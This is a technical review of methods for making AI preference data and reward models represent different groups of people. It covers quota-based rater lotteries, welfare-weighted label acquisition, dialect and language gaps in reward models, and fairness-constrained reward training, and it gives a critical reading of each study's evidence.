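DemPO starts with a pool of raters and sets a quota for each category of each attribute. Any set of $k$ raters that meets all the quotas is a feasible panel. The LEXIMIN algorithm then assigns a probability to each feasible panel. It makes the lowest chance of selection for any rater as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Raters with identical attributes get equal chances.

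Suppose a pool has four raters, three from group A and one from group B, and a panel of two must include one from each group. The three feasible panels each pair the B rater with a different A rater. A lottery that always picked the same panel would meet the quotas but leave two raters with no chance of selection. LEXIMIN instead gives each panel a probability of 1/3, so the selection probability $\pi_i$ is 1 for the B rater and 1/3 for each A rater. Across the four raters, these probabilities add up to 2, the size of the panel.

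The developer can use the lottery in two ways. The hard panel is a single draw, and the model trains only on the comparisons of the people selected. If rater $i$ supplied $N_i$ comparisons and $L_i$ is the model's average loss on them, the hard panel $S$ has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i.$$

Using each person's average stops someone with 80 comparisons from counting four times as much as someone with 20. The soft panel keeps everyone and weights each person by their chance of selection:

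$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i.$$

Rater $i$ appears in the hard panel with probability $\pi_i$, so the expected value of the hard loss over all possible panels equals the soft loss. In the four-rater example, the soft loss gives half the weight to the B rater and a sixth to each A rater, as does the hard loss on average. Post-stratification would give the same three-to-one ratio between a B rater and an A rater. With several attributes, post-stratification and the lottery can give different weights, because the lottery can't give anyone a probability above 1.

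The soft panel should also be more precise than one hard panel. No $\pi_i$ exceeds 1, so $\sum \pi_i^2 \le \sum \pi_i = k$. The soft panel's effective sample size, $k^2/\sum\pi_i^2$, is therefore at least $k$, the size of one hard panel, and usually larger.

Quotas limit the size of the panel. If a group that makes up 10% of the population must make up at least 9% of the panel, and the pool has only 13 members of that group, the panel can have at most 144 people, however many others are available. Sana and colleagues applied DemPO to PRISM, with quotas matching US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The largest panel that met these quotas had 145 of the 1,394 people in the pool.

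### Did the panel produce a better model?

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models of three sizes on four versions of the data: the hard panel, the soft panel, the full unweighted pool, and a sample that PRISM's creators had matched to the US population. They evaluated the models against 75 principles for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to each question five times.

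The largest model trained on the hard panel's comparisons beat the one trained on the full pool 61.8% of the time. The soft panel's model beat the full-pool model only 52.0% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The table shows how many of the other four models each one beat on average and how many times training used each pair. The number of uses is calculated from the reported training settings.

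| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Uses of each pair | Models beaten, 1B | Models beaten, 3B | Models beaten, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| US-matched sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

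The soft panel's lead over the full pool grew from 0.038 at 1 billion parameters to 0.045 at 3 billion and 0.076 at 8 billion. The hard panel's lead at the same sizes rose from 0.49 to 0.56, then fell to 0.53. The 8-billion-parameter model comes from a different Llama release than the other two, so size may not be the only reason for these changes.

Sana and colleagues conclude that a representative panel makes the model better reflect the public's values. But the hard and soft panels give each group the same weight on average, and the soft panel has ten times as many comparisons. If representation were the main cause, the soft panel should have done about as well as the hard one, but it finished much closer to the full pool.

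The amount of repetition explains the ranking at least as well. Every model trained for 3,538 steps, so those with less data trained on each pair more often. Models with more repetition ranked higher, apart from the tie between the soft panel and the full pool. Sana and colleagues shortened training for the two small datasets until those models had changed by the same amount as the others, and the ranking stayed the same. But the hard panel's pairs still appeared about 12 times each. They didn't train a model on data from 145 people picked at random, which would have separated the effect of quotas from that of a small dataset.

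Comparing the soft panel with the full pool avoids this problem, but the two differ in more than demographic weighting. The soft panel also gives each rater's comparisons equal total weight before applying $\pi_i$, while in the full pool, raters with more comparisons count for more. The 2-point advantage could come from either difference. Its size is at least consistent with the small shifts one would expect from demographic weights.

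Luck may also have affected the result, because Sana and colleagues drew only one hard panel. The confidence interval for its win rate, 60.2–63.4%, reflects uncertainty about the questions but not about which 145 people the lottery selected. Only 56 of them were in the United States, and the other 89 were in Britain and elsewhere. It is odd for a mostly foreign panel to represent American values better than an all-American sample, although the panel matched the US population on more attributes.

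Finally, the result is weak evidence about under-represented groups. Principles that pass a vote are likely to be ones most people accept, and nobody from any group compared the models' answers. The experiment also didn't measure how accurately the models predicted each group's choices. A model trained on a hard panel's feedback could score well on the principles and still serve Black or older users no better than one trained on the full pool's feedback.

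### Valuing labels by whom they help

Quotas ignore how well the model already predicts someone's preferences. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) try to collect labels where they correct the most errors, with extra priority for selected people. Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), first has a language model guess every person's choice on every comparison. It then spends a limited budget on true labels for some of those choices and uses the guesses for the rest.

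Let $\hat p_{ij}$ be the predicted probability that person $i$ prefers the first answer in comparison $j$, and let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. If each person has $M$ comparisons, person $i$'s utility is

$$U_i = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j\ \text{unlabelled}} \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_{ij} - Y_{ij})^2\big].$$

This is 1 minus the average Brier loss, with labelled comparisons counted as free of error. WAPA combines everyone's utility into a single measure of welfare:

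$$J = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{(U_i + \varepsilon)^\rho}{\rho}.$$

The developer chooses a priority group, whose weights $w_i$ are $\gamma$ times everyone else's. The inequality parameter $\rho$ is at most 1. At $\rho = 1$, an improvement counts equally whatever the recipient's utility, and lower values favour people with low utility. At $\rho = 0$, a logarithm replaces the power. As $\rho$ becomes very negative, the priority weights stop mattering and only the worst-served person counts. The constant $\varepsilon$, set to 0.5 in the main experiments, keeps the formula well behaved when utility is low.

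If a label would remove an expected loss of $s_{ij}$, it raises welfare by approximately

$$\frac{s_{ij}}{M}\; w_i\,(U_i+\varepsilon)^{\rho-1}.$$

Suppose WAPA must choose among three comparisons, each from a different person. The last column scales the gains so that a non-priority person with a utility of 0.90 has the same scaled gain in both settings.

| Person | In priority group | Utility | Expected loss removed | Gain at $\gamma=1$, $\rho=1$ | Gain at $\gamma=2$, $\rho=-5$ |
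|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | No | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With equal priorities, the label goes to person 1, whose predicted choice is least accurate. The second setting reverses the order. Person 2's label counts 56% more because person 2 is worse served, and person 3's label counts double.

WAPA has to estimate $s_{ij}$ before anyone provides the label. It asks three larger language models to predict the same choice and averages their answers. If that average is $\hat\mu_{ij}$, the expected loss is

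$$s_{ij} = (\hat p_{ij} - \hat\mu_{ij})^2 + \hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat\mu_{ij}).$$

Suppose the first model gives an answer a 90% chance and the larger models give it 30%. The score is $0.36 + 0.21 = 0.57$, compared with 0.25 for a pair where all the models predict 50%. Uncertainty sampling would choose the second pair. WAPA can therefore find comparisons where a model is confident but wrong, provided the larger models are more accurate. If all the models predict 90% but only 10% of some group would choose that answer, the score is just 0.09, while the true expected loss for that group is 0.73.

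The method picks the comparison with the largest estimated gain, updates that person's utility and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this greedy rule gives the highest possible estimated welfare for the budget. They first sort each person's comparisons from the largest expected loss to the smallest. Each further label for that person then adds no more welfare than the last, because the losses get smaller and the person's utility rises. A label for one person doesn't change anyone else's utility, so the largest remaining gain is always at the top of someone's list. Taking it each time therefore collects the largest gains overall.

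The proof depends on the predictions staying fixed. That is reasonable while labels are being chosen, but once training begins, one person's labels change the predictions for everyone. The theorem therefore applies to the quality of the labels in the dataset, not to the model trained on them. Cai and colleagues' guarantee for dividing a budget between groups similarly required that one group's labels not affect another's.

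### Results after training

Ding and colleagues tested WAPA on four collections of invented people, described as living in Africa, Asia, North America or Europe. Each collection had 67 to 77 people, with more than 600 comparisons per person. A language model had generated their "true" preferences, so the budget bought no human labels. The priority group was a random tenth of the people in each collection.

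They bought labels for 20% of the comparisons and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these labels and the guesses for the other 80%. They then tested how well the model predicted the same people's choices on new prompts. The table gives averages over the four collections at $\gamma = 2$ and $\rho = -5$. Utility is out of 100, and a model that always predicts 50% would score 75.

| Source of labels | Average utility | Utility, worst-served tenth | Accuracy |
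|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses only | 83.2 | 78.4 | 74.8% |
| 20% bought at random | 83.9 | 79.4 | 75.9% |
| 20% bought by entropy | 83.9 | 79.3 | 76.2% |
| 20% bought by BAL-PM | 84.1 | 79.7 | 76.2% |
| 20% bought by WAPA | 84.5 | 80.7 | 77.3% |
| All true labels | 84.9 | 81.5 | 77.7% |

WAPA did better than all the alternatives, including BAL-PM, an earlier method that combines disagreement between models with variety among prompts. Its advantage was largest for the worst-served tenth of people, whom selecting by entropy helped no more than random selection did. Across the four collections, and for both familiar and new people, WAPA recovered 75–86% of the average gap between training only on guessed labels and training on all the true labels, while entropy recovered 40–49%.

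These percentages represent small gains, because the whole gap is less than 2 points of utility. They also depend on the model being trained. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the gap was more than 6 points and WAPA recovered 28–33% of it. The absolute gain was larger, at 1.8 to 2.1 points, but random selection achieved most of it too.

Part of WAPA's advantage comes from its access to three larger, stronger models. Before any training, labelling a random 20% of the African collection raised the dataset's utility from 81.9 to 85.5. Replacing the small model's predictions with those of the larger models raised it almost as much, to 85.3, without any true labels. If the larger models' predictions also fill in the unlabelled comparisons, WAPA's lead over random selection at equal priorities shrinks from 4.9 points to 1.6. A developer with access to stronger models should probably use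 their predictions before paying for more labels.

Ding and colleagues also tested how well the choice of labels works on 3,130 Americans' answers to opinion surveys. WAPA beat the other methods on average utility in all four US regions. This test involved no training, and the survey questions were not about chatbot answers.

### The priorities themselves made almost no difference

The choice of priority group strongly affected how the labels were distributed. At $\rho = 1$, doubling the priority group's weight gave the group more than a third of the budget. In the African collection, this was enough to provide true labels for about three quarters of the group's comparisons, compared with a fifth under random selection. The group's label quality rose by 9 to 10 points across the four collections.

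Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of priorities on two collections, again using new prompts for the same people, and found that the benefit disappeared after training.

| $\gamma$ | $\rho$ | North America, worst-served tenth | North America, priority group | Africa, worst-served tenth | Africa, priority group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 80.26 | 85.18 | 81.12 | 84.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 80.27 | 85.08 | 81.25 | 83.90 |
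| 1 | −5 | 80.36 | 85.07 | 81.21 | 83.98 |
| 2 | −5 | 80.25 | 85.12 | 81.23 | 83.98 |
| All true labels | | 80.72 | 85.24 | 81.82 | 84.06 |

Finding comparisons where the model was wrong mattered more than deciding whose errors to correct first. No measure changed by more than 0.13 points across the four settings, while WAPA beat random and entropy selection by at least 0.37 points on every measure. At $\rho = 1$, giving the priority group more labels slightly lowered its score in both collections, though differences this small could easily be noise from a single training run.

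Priorities could still matter in other settings. The priority group's score was already within about 0.2 points of its score with all the true labels, so extra labels could barely improve it. The group was also chosen at random, so its members shared no distinctive preferences, and other people's labels were probably nearly as useful as their own for predicting their choices. A fairer test would use a group whose choices the model mispredicts in a consistent way.

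The inequality setting, $\rho = -5$, was also milder than it looks. In the African collection, average utility before labelling was 81.9, and the worst-served tenth averaged 77.1. The same correction therefore counts only $(1.319/1.271)^6 \approx 1.25$ times as much for a typical member of the worst-served tenth as for an average person. Differences in $s_{ij}$ between comparisons can easily outweigh this difference in weight.

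A small human evaluation gives only weak support for WAPA's labels. Thirteen raters ranked answers from four models in 96 cases, judging how well each answer suited the described person. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, compared with 2.75 for random selection, 2.65 for entropy and 2.31 for training on all the true labels. The researchers picked cases partly for readability, and 76 of the 96 had only one rater. In the other 20, raters agreed about which of two answers was better 48% of the time, no better than chance.

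The same exercise shows that an AI judge can disagree with people. When a DeepSeek model ranked the answers in these 96 cases, it put random selection first on average, while people put it last. Sana and colleagues relied entirely on GPT-5.2 as their judge. Their evidence for its reliability is that its five rankings of the same answers usually agreed, which shows that it is consistent but not that it agrees with people. GPT-5.2 may well be a better judge than the DeepSeek model, and judging whether an answer follows a stated principle may be easier than judging whether it suits a person.

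### What carries over to explicit reward models

Both experiments used DPO, where the reward is only implicit in the language model's probabilities. But the link between hard and soft panels holds for any loss averaged over raters, including the Bradley–Terry loss of an explicit reward model. The drawback of unequal weights also applies to these losses, at least approximately.

The measured effects are less certain to carry over to ordinary RLHF. Sana and colleagues judged finished answers, which in ordinary RLHF would also depend on how strongly the developer optimised the language model against the reward. Ding and colleagues came closer to testing a reward model, because they checked how well the implicit reward predicted people's choices between fixed answers. But Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that DPO's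 implicit reward generalises less well than an explicit reward model, especially when test data differ from training data. An explicit model trained on the same labels would probably predict new people's choices better. That could make careful selection less necessary, since randomly sampled labels would already support better predictions for new people, or more valuable, since each correction would improve predictions for more people.

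A bigger difference is that Ding and colleagues' model is given a description of the person whose choice it is predicting. It can learn that one person wants a religious answer and another a secular one, so labels from the first need not worsen its predictions for the second. A pooled reward model gets no such description. If a tenth of the raters supplied a third of the labels, they would cast about a third of the votes on every pair they shared with others. Priorities that hardly mattered in this experiment could therefore shift a pooled model's rankings in ways that make it worse for other people.

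A direct test would train explicit reward models on several quota panels and several random panels, matched in size, number of comparisons and repetition, then measure the models' accuracy for each group on comparisons from new raters. PRISM could support this test for its larger groups. Its raters supplied about 41 pairs each, so nine people would provide the 350 test labels needed for a 5-point margin of error. But pairs from the same person aren't independent, so a trustworthy estimate would need many more people.

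## What changes when the groups are communities of prompt writers?

A pooled reward model receives the prompt as input, but not the rater's identity. This makes communities of prompt writers easier to serve than groups of raters. A prompt's language, dialect or subject often indicates which community it came from, so a single model can learn a different ranking of answers for each community.

In the two-group example, 80% of group A and 30% of group B chose answer 1, and the model had to average their votes because both groups judged the same prompt. Suppose A's members had asked the question in English and B's in Swahili. The model could then fit a reward gap of 1.39 for the English prompt and −0.85 for the Swahili one. Extra Swahili comparisons would improve the ranking for B without outvoting A. They would still use money that could have bought English comparisons, the same trade-off as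 in fair sampling for classifiers.

This works only if the model connects features of the prompt with features of the answer. Let $D(x)$ be 1 if a prompt is in a dialect and 0 otherwise, and let $F(y)$ measure how formal an answer is. If the reward is $aF(y) + bD(x)$, the second term is the same for both answers and cancels out, so formality counts equally for everyone. Adding a term $c\,D(x)F(y)$ makes the reward difference

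$$\big(a + c\,D(x)\big)\big(F(y_1) - F(y_2)\big),$$

and formality can now help an answer to one community and hurt it with another. To learn $c$, the model needs comparisons between formal and informal answers for both kinds of prompt.

Language models represent dialect internally. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that a simple classifier could tell African American Language (AAL) from standard American English with at least 99% accuracy, using the internal states of nine language models. But a model can represent a prompt's dialect without having learned which answers speakers of that dialect prefer.

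### Who belongs to a community?

Developers have to infer a writer's dialect or culture because prompts rarely state it, whereas loan records usually include the applicant's sex. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) used software to look for AAL and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A panel of annotators checked 18 of the flagged requests and confirmed only three.

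False alarms outnumber correct flags because real cases are rare. Kou and colleagues estimate that about 0.12% of English conversations in WildChat open with a message containing one of the AAL features they checked. If a detector caught all of these messages and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the others, five out of six flags would be wrong. A sampler that relied on it would use most of the community's budget on other people's prompts. Even with a perfect detector, finding 350 genuine prompts for a test set would require searching almost 300,000 conversations.

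No detector can identify community members whose prompts look like everyone else's. *Rejected Dialects* cites interviews and other qualitative studies in which AAL speakers describe switching to mainstream English to get better results from language technology. When they switch, the reward model can't learn a separate ranking for them, which is the same problem as for rater groups.

There is also no agreed list of communities. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) points out that culture varies within a language, through dialect, levels of formality and the mixing of languages. A Nigerian student asking a legal question in English belongs to several communities at once. Some datasets record a subject, such as the Reddit comparisons used in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), which come from forums for legal advice, science questions and simple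 explanations. But a forum's name doesn't indicate its users' dialect or country, and a chatbot's mix of users can change whenever it becomes popular somewhere new.

### Whose prompts and whose judgements?

Raters from outside a community may rate its prompts, and its members may rate other people's prompts. The prompt writer and the rater can each be inside or outside the community, and a reward model learns different things from each of the four combinations.

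| Prompt writer | Rater | What the comparison teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Member | How members want their own requests answered |
| Member | Outsider | How outsiders think members' requests should be answered |
| Outsider | Member | How members judge answers to other people's requests |
| Outsider | Outsider | What outsiders want, including general qualities such as accuracy |

Comparisons are the most direct evidence of what a community wants when its members both write the prompts and judge the answers. *CARE* (2025) recruited native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese to write culture-specific questions and judge answers to them. Other native speakers gave similar judgements. However, most of the raters were international students, and people who have never lived abroad might judge differently.

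Having outsiders rate answers to a community's prompts can do harm. Suppose 70% of the community would choose answer 1 to one of its prompts, but only 40% of outsiders would. If five outsiders rate the pair, answer 1 still wins the vote 32% of the time. With 101 outsiders, that falls to about 2%. The extra labels make the dataset appear to cover the community well, but the reward model more reliably learns the ranking most members reject. Answer 1 would win on average if members supplied more than a third of the labels.

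Language models are also outsiders, and comparisons may be a bad format for them. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate tweets in AAL and standard English on 12 traits. Bias was stronger when the models rated both versions together than when they rated each alone. This matters for preference data when the two answers differ in dialect.

When members rate outsiders' prompts, their votes are pooled with everyone else's to produce a single ranking. Applying demographic quotas to a general pool of prompts yields labels of this kind. These labels may make general answers more acceptable to members, but they add no examples of what members ask.

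The gaps that Li and colleagues found in PRISM mix the effects of the prompt and the rater. To separate them, a study would need community members and outsiders to rate responses to both groups' prompts.

### Evidence on dialects

*Rejected Dialects* is the most direct test of reward models on a dialect. It used rules for African American Language (AAL) grammar and spelling to rewrite the prompt and both answers in 1,843 comparisons from RewardBench, a standard test. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten versions, by an average of 4 percentage points, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant.

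The rewriting itself may explain part of the drop. AAL speakers rated the spelling rules' output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The test also depends on people preferring the same answer after both are rewritten. In practice, a chatbot is much more likely to answer an AAL prompt in standard English, and the test did not measure accuracy in that case.

Yang's results suggest that the problem goes beyond unusual spelling. Rewriting reasoning questions in AAL lowered language models' accuracy by 3.1 points, while translating them or adding random typing errors lowered it by at most 1.2. But Yang tested language models on solving problems, not reward models on predicting preferences.

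Given the same AAL prompt, all 17 reward models also tended to score a mainstream English answer above its AAL version. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, which had no prompts, six models scored the mainstream versions significantly higher, nine scored the AAL versions significantly higher and two showed no significant preference. The strong preference for mainstream English on RewardBench may therefore be partly due to its AAL being artificial.

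Yang also tested ten reward models by pairing the same answer with an AAL prompt and with its standard version. The answer scored higher with the standard prompt on algorithm problems and with the AAL prompt on logic and planning, which Yang interprets as unstable dialect bias. But the test compares rewards across different prompts, so it can't show that a model ranks answers less accurately for either dialect.

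Earlier work suggests that much of the disparity between dialects arises before preference training. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) had language models guess the secret word in transcripts of a game played by American, Indian and Nigerian English speakers. Accuracy differed by about 1 percentage point between dialects before the models learned to follow instructions and by up to 17.1 points afterwards. In one model, supervised training on example answers raised accuracy by 29 points for American English, 20 for Nigerian and 15 for Indian, while preference training changed it much less.

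The same study shows that a reward model's bias doesn't always reach the language model. The Starling reward model gave answers naming almost any other country a lower average score than answers naming the United States, but the language model trained with it did not appear to inherit this bias.

Kou and colleagues later followed ten families of open models through each stage of training. By the end, the models rarely replied in any dialect. But after adjusting for how likely each reply already was, the researchers found that preference training in all ten families favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching AAL or Singlish. The difference was small and may be partly because spelling is easier to match than grammar.

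### How much dialect data is enough?

Kou and colleagues also varied the amount of dialect in preference data. Their detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the prompts in two open preference datasets as dialect, and the true share is probably lower. They used DPO to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 120,000 ordinary pairs plus extra pairs that ranked a reply in the user's dialect above a standard one.

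The measure was how much more dialect the model used with dialect speakers than with others, divided by the same difference in the users' own messages. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect on dialect features absent from the extra pairs. Adding 60,000, a third of the data, raised the measure by 0.043 on average, but the model also began using dialect with people who had written in standard English.

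A more balanced set of 60,000 pairs, which also included pairs where a standard reply beat a dialect reply for standard English users and pairs that penalised exaggerated dialect, worked better. The measure rose by 0.173, with no detectable increase in dialect for standard English users. Removing the standard English users' pairs reduced the gain to 0.008. As the formula for $c$ suggests, a sampler should select pairs that show the same contrast between answers in more than one community, instead of only adding prompts from the scarce one.

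These results don't establish how much data a reward model needs. The balanced pairs failed three of the five tests the researchers had set in advance, and the gain was only 0.017 on an 8-billion-parameter model. The experiment measured how the model writes rather than how accurately it predicts choices.

More importantly, the researchers decided which replies should win. *Rejected Dialects* cites a study in which AAL speakers rated an AAL chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than a standard English one. To find out whether a community would like replies in its dialect, a developer has to ask its members.

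### Evidence on languages

When the communities are language groups, comparisons from outside a community are often surprisingly useful. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), reward models trained on English preferences scored higher on average in other languages than models trained on preferences in those languages. In *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024), people judged the finished language models, and sometimes preferred those trained with a reward model from another language to those trained with one from the target language.

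More natural data does not automatically produce a better reward either. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) compared a reward derived from an English-trained model with a reward model trained on multilingual votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. On average, the English-derived reward agreed with GPT-4o's judgements more often. But the comparison relied on GPT-4o's judgements rather than those of native speakers, and the two reward models differed in more than the language of their data.

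Other experiments support mixing languages in the training data. *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling* (2025) varied the share of English in the training data for models that grade reasoning steps. Most of the gains came while English made up less than half of the data, and accuracy declined slightly above that share. A mix with 70% English still beat English alone. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a reward model trained only on the dataset's multilingual comparisons scored 82.4% on a general test, while one trained on its English comparisons scored 79.9%. This suggests that multilingual data doesn't have to reduce general accuracy, although an overall score can't show which communities gained.

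How developers combine languages within a comparison also matters. *CroCo* (2026) paired answers in different languages and found that the prompt should be in the same language as the preferred answer.

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the best guide to how many examples a language needs, though it did not test reward models. It tested models that assign probabilities to a fixed set of options, such as whether a request is harmful. In 81 training runs, examples in the target language helped mainly where accuracy had been far below the English level, and the benefit diminished after about 2,000 examples. More data did not close the largest gaps. The underlying language model also made a big difference. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 14 to 18 points for models built on Qwen3.8 but by only 3 to 6 points for the others.

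Translated tests can hide these gaps. Du and colleagues compared human and AI translations of the same questions in 23 combinations of test and language, and models did better on the AI translation every time. On a Tamil reading test, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation, but only 6.2 points lower with the AI one. M-RewardBench, a common test of multilingual reward models, translates existing prompts and answers into 23 languages. Even perfect translations into Tamil would not test whether a model can rank answers to the questions Tamil speakers ask, because the questions would still come from outsiders.

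### Choosing prompts without group labels

If developers can't reliably label every prompt by community, they could label only a small validation set and look for training data that helps the communities in it. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed this approach for classifiers in *Fairness Without Harm*. Their method, Fair Influential Sampling, estimates how training on one new item would change accuracy and fairness on the validation set.

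If $g$ is the gradient of the training loss on the new item, one training step changes the parameters by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Let $G$ be the gradient of a measure of unfairness on the validation set. To a first approximation, the step changes unfairness by

$$-\eta\, g \cdot G.$$

A similar product with the gradient $A$ of the validation loss predicts the change in accuracy. Only $G$ depends on group membership, so items in the pool need no group labels. Suppose $A = (1, 0)$ and $G = (-1, 3)$. An item with $g = (2, 1)$ has a product of 2 with $A$ and 1 with $G$, so it should reduce both validation loss and unfairness. An item with $g = (-1, 2)$ has products of -1 and 7. It would reduce unfairness more, but the method rejects it because it would increase validation loss.

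The gradient also depends on the item's label, which nobody has provided yet. The method therefore assigns each item a provisional label, ranks the items and collects true labels for the highest-ranked ones. It then repeats the calculation with the true labels and discards items that no longer pass.

This procedure would misrepresent a community's preferences if it were applied to comparisons. In the linear Bradley–Terry model, $g = -(h-p)d$, so the two choices push the parameters in opposite directions. For any pair that affects fairness, one choice therefore reduces unfairness and the other increases it. If 70% of members make the choice that reduces unfairness and 30% make the other, the method would discard the 30% and train the model as if the community were unanimous. A developer who adapts the procedure to preferences should keep every label members provide.

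The rule for guessing labels is also a problem, because in a comparison it picks whichever answer the model already scores higher. Suppose the model predicts answer 1 with a probability of 0.95, but a member would choose answer 2. The guessed label gives a factor $h-p$ of 0.05, while the true label gives −0.95. The method would therefore estimate an effect with the wrong sign and one-nineteenth of the true size.

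Pang and colleagues tested their method on photographs and on the Adult and COMPAS data. On the photographs, it generally reduced unfairness compared with random sampling, at similar accuracy. When the task was to predict whether someone was young, for example, the gap in demographic parity fell from 0.158 to 0.104. The method made no clear difference on Adult or COMPAS.

The validation sets contained 1,996 photographs, 1,800 Adult records and 247 COMPAS records, all labelled by group. Pang and colleagues report that smaller sets also work, but when they cut the number of photographs to about 400, the gap in equal opportunity grew on all four tasks, and on one it rose from 0.129 to 0.300.

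The amount of computing required is realistic for reward models. Under the earlier assumptions, calculating gradients for 20,000 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 40 minutes, compared with a year and a half for retraining on every possible label. A validation set of 2,800 comparisons would add about six minutes. The gradients are large, but Pang and colleagues used only the last two layers of their image model, and Yang compressed each full gradient to 8,192 numbers. Finding validation prompts would be harder, since a developer would probably have to ask community members to write them.

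Gradients may also match prompts by how they look. Yang found that the gradients of the AAL and standard versions of the same text were less similar (0.35, where 1 is identical) than those of two unrelated standard texts (0.57). Randomly changing capital letters had a similar effect, at 0.34. Influence scores might therefore pick out AAL prompts without a detector but miss standard English comparisons that teach the same preference. Yang measured gradients for predicting text, so reward models may behave differently.

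### What share should each community get?

The obvious target is each community's share of current users. *mR3* (2025) describes about 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes, of which 52% were in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. Roughly 40 million people speak Polish and more than a billion speak Chinese, so these shares mostly reflect who visits the website. This target can also keep a community neglected, because members who get bad answers tend to leave, which reduces the community's share of the next dataset.

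Population shares avoid this, but developers have to decide which population to use and whether to count second languages. Equal shares depend even more on how developers define communities. If developers split one of two communities into two dialects, that community's share of the data rises from a half to two thirds.

Suppose 1,000 labels can be collected from two communities, and the smaller one makes up 10% of current users but 30% of the population. Collecting $n$ labels from a community leaves an avoidable error of $100/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points for that community, and labels from one community don't reduce the error for the other.

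| Target | Labels, large and small | Error, large | Error, small | Average, current users | Average, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current users | 900, 100 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Lowest average for current users | 812, 188 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Population | 700, 300 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Equal shares | 500, 500 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Sampling in proportion to current users is not the best policy even for those users. Sampling by population shares gives them the same average error, to one decimal place, because the small community's first few hundred labels reduce its error so much. Equal shares help the small community most but raise the average error for current users by half a point. If comparisons from the large community also improved the model's predictions for the small one, as often happens between languages, the small community would start with a lower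 error and extra labels would help it less.

A developer could instead guarantee each community a minimum number of labels and divide the rest by population or use. Du and colleagues' results suggest a minimum of around 2,000 for languages where accuracy is far below that for English, and far fewer for other languages. Giving 2,000 to each of the 126 languages in the Chatbot Arena data would take 252,000 labels, so most developers would have to measure the accuracy gaps first.

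## What can training methods do for under-represented groups that sampling cannot?

Sampling changes whose choices shape a pooled reward model's scores, but the model still applies the same scores to everyone. Training methods can also penalise the model for serving groups unequally, give each group its own reward, or adjust the scores for each rater.

The theory in *MaxMin-RLHF* suggests how little sampling can do about preference conflict. Let $\eta$ be a group's share of the feedback. Even with unlimited data, the distance between the pooled model's weights and the weights that would suit the group is at least

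$$\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta)}{4D},$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and $D$ limits the size of the features. Raising the group's share from 5% to 20% lowers this minimum by only 16%, although the actual distance could fall by more.

### Penalising unequal treatment

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* proposes FARO, which adds a fairness condition to ordinary reward training. Let $p_w$ be the probability that the model gives to the answer a person chose. FARO has three versions:

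- FARO-dp (demographic parity) requires the average $p_w$ to be the same for every group.
- FARO-eo (equalised odds) requires equal averages among the comparisons that the model ranks correctly, and again among those it ranks wrongly.
- FARO-cf (counterfactual fairness) requires equal averages among people who share another attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age.

FARO-eo is weaker than its name suggests. Suppose $p_w$ is 0.8 whenever the model is right and 0.2 whenever it is wrong. The model meets the FARO-eo condition exactly, even if it is right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for another. FARO-dp would detect the problem, because the average $p_w$ is 0.74 for the first group and 0.56 for the second.

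To enforce a condition, FARO solves

$$\min_\phi \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathcal{L}(\phi) + \lambda^\top C(\phi),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss and $C$ measures how far each gap exceeds its permitted size. The penalty $\lambda$ grows while a gap is too large and shrinks once it is small enough. FARO compares every group with one reference group, so eight groups need 7 comparisons instead of 28. The drawback is that two groups can each be within 2 points of the reference and still be 4 points apart.

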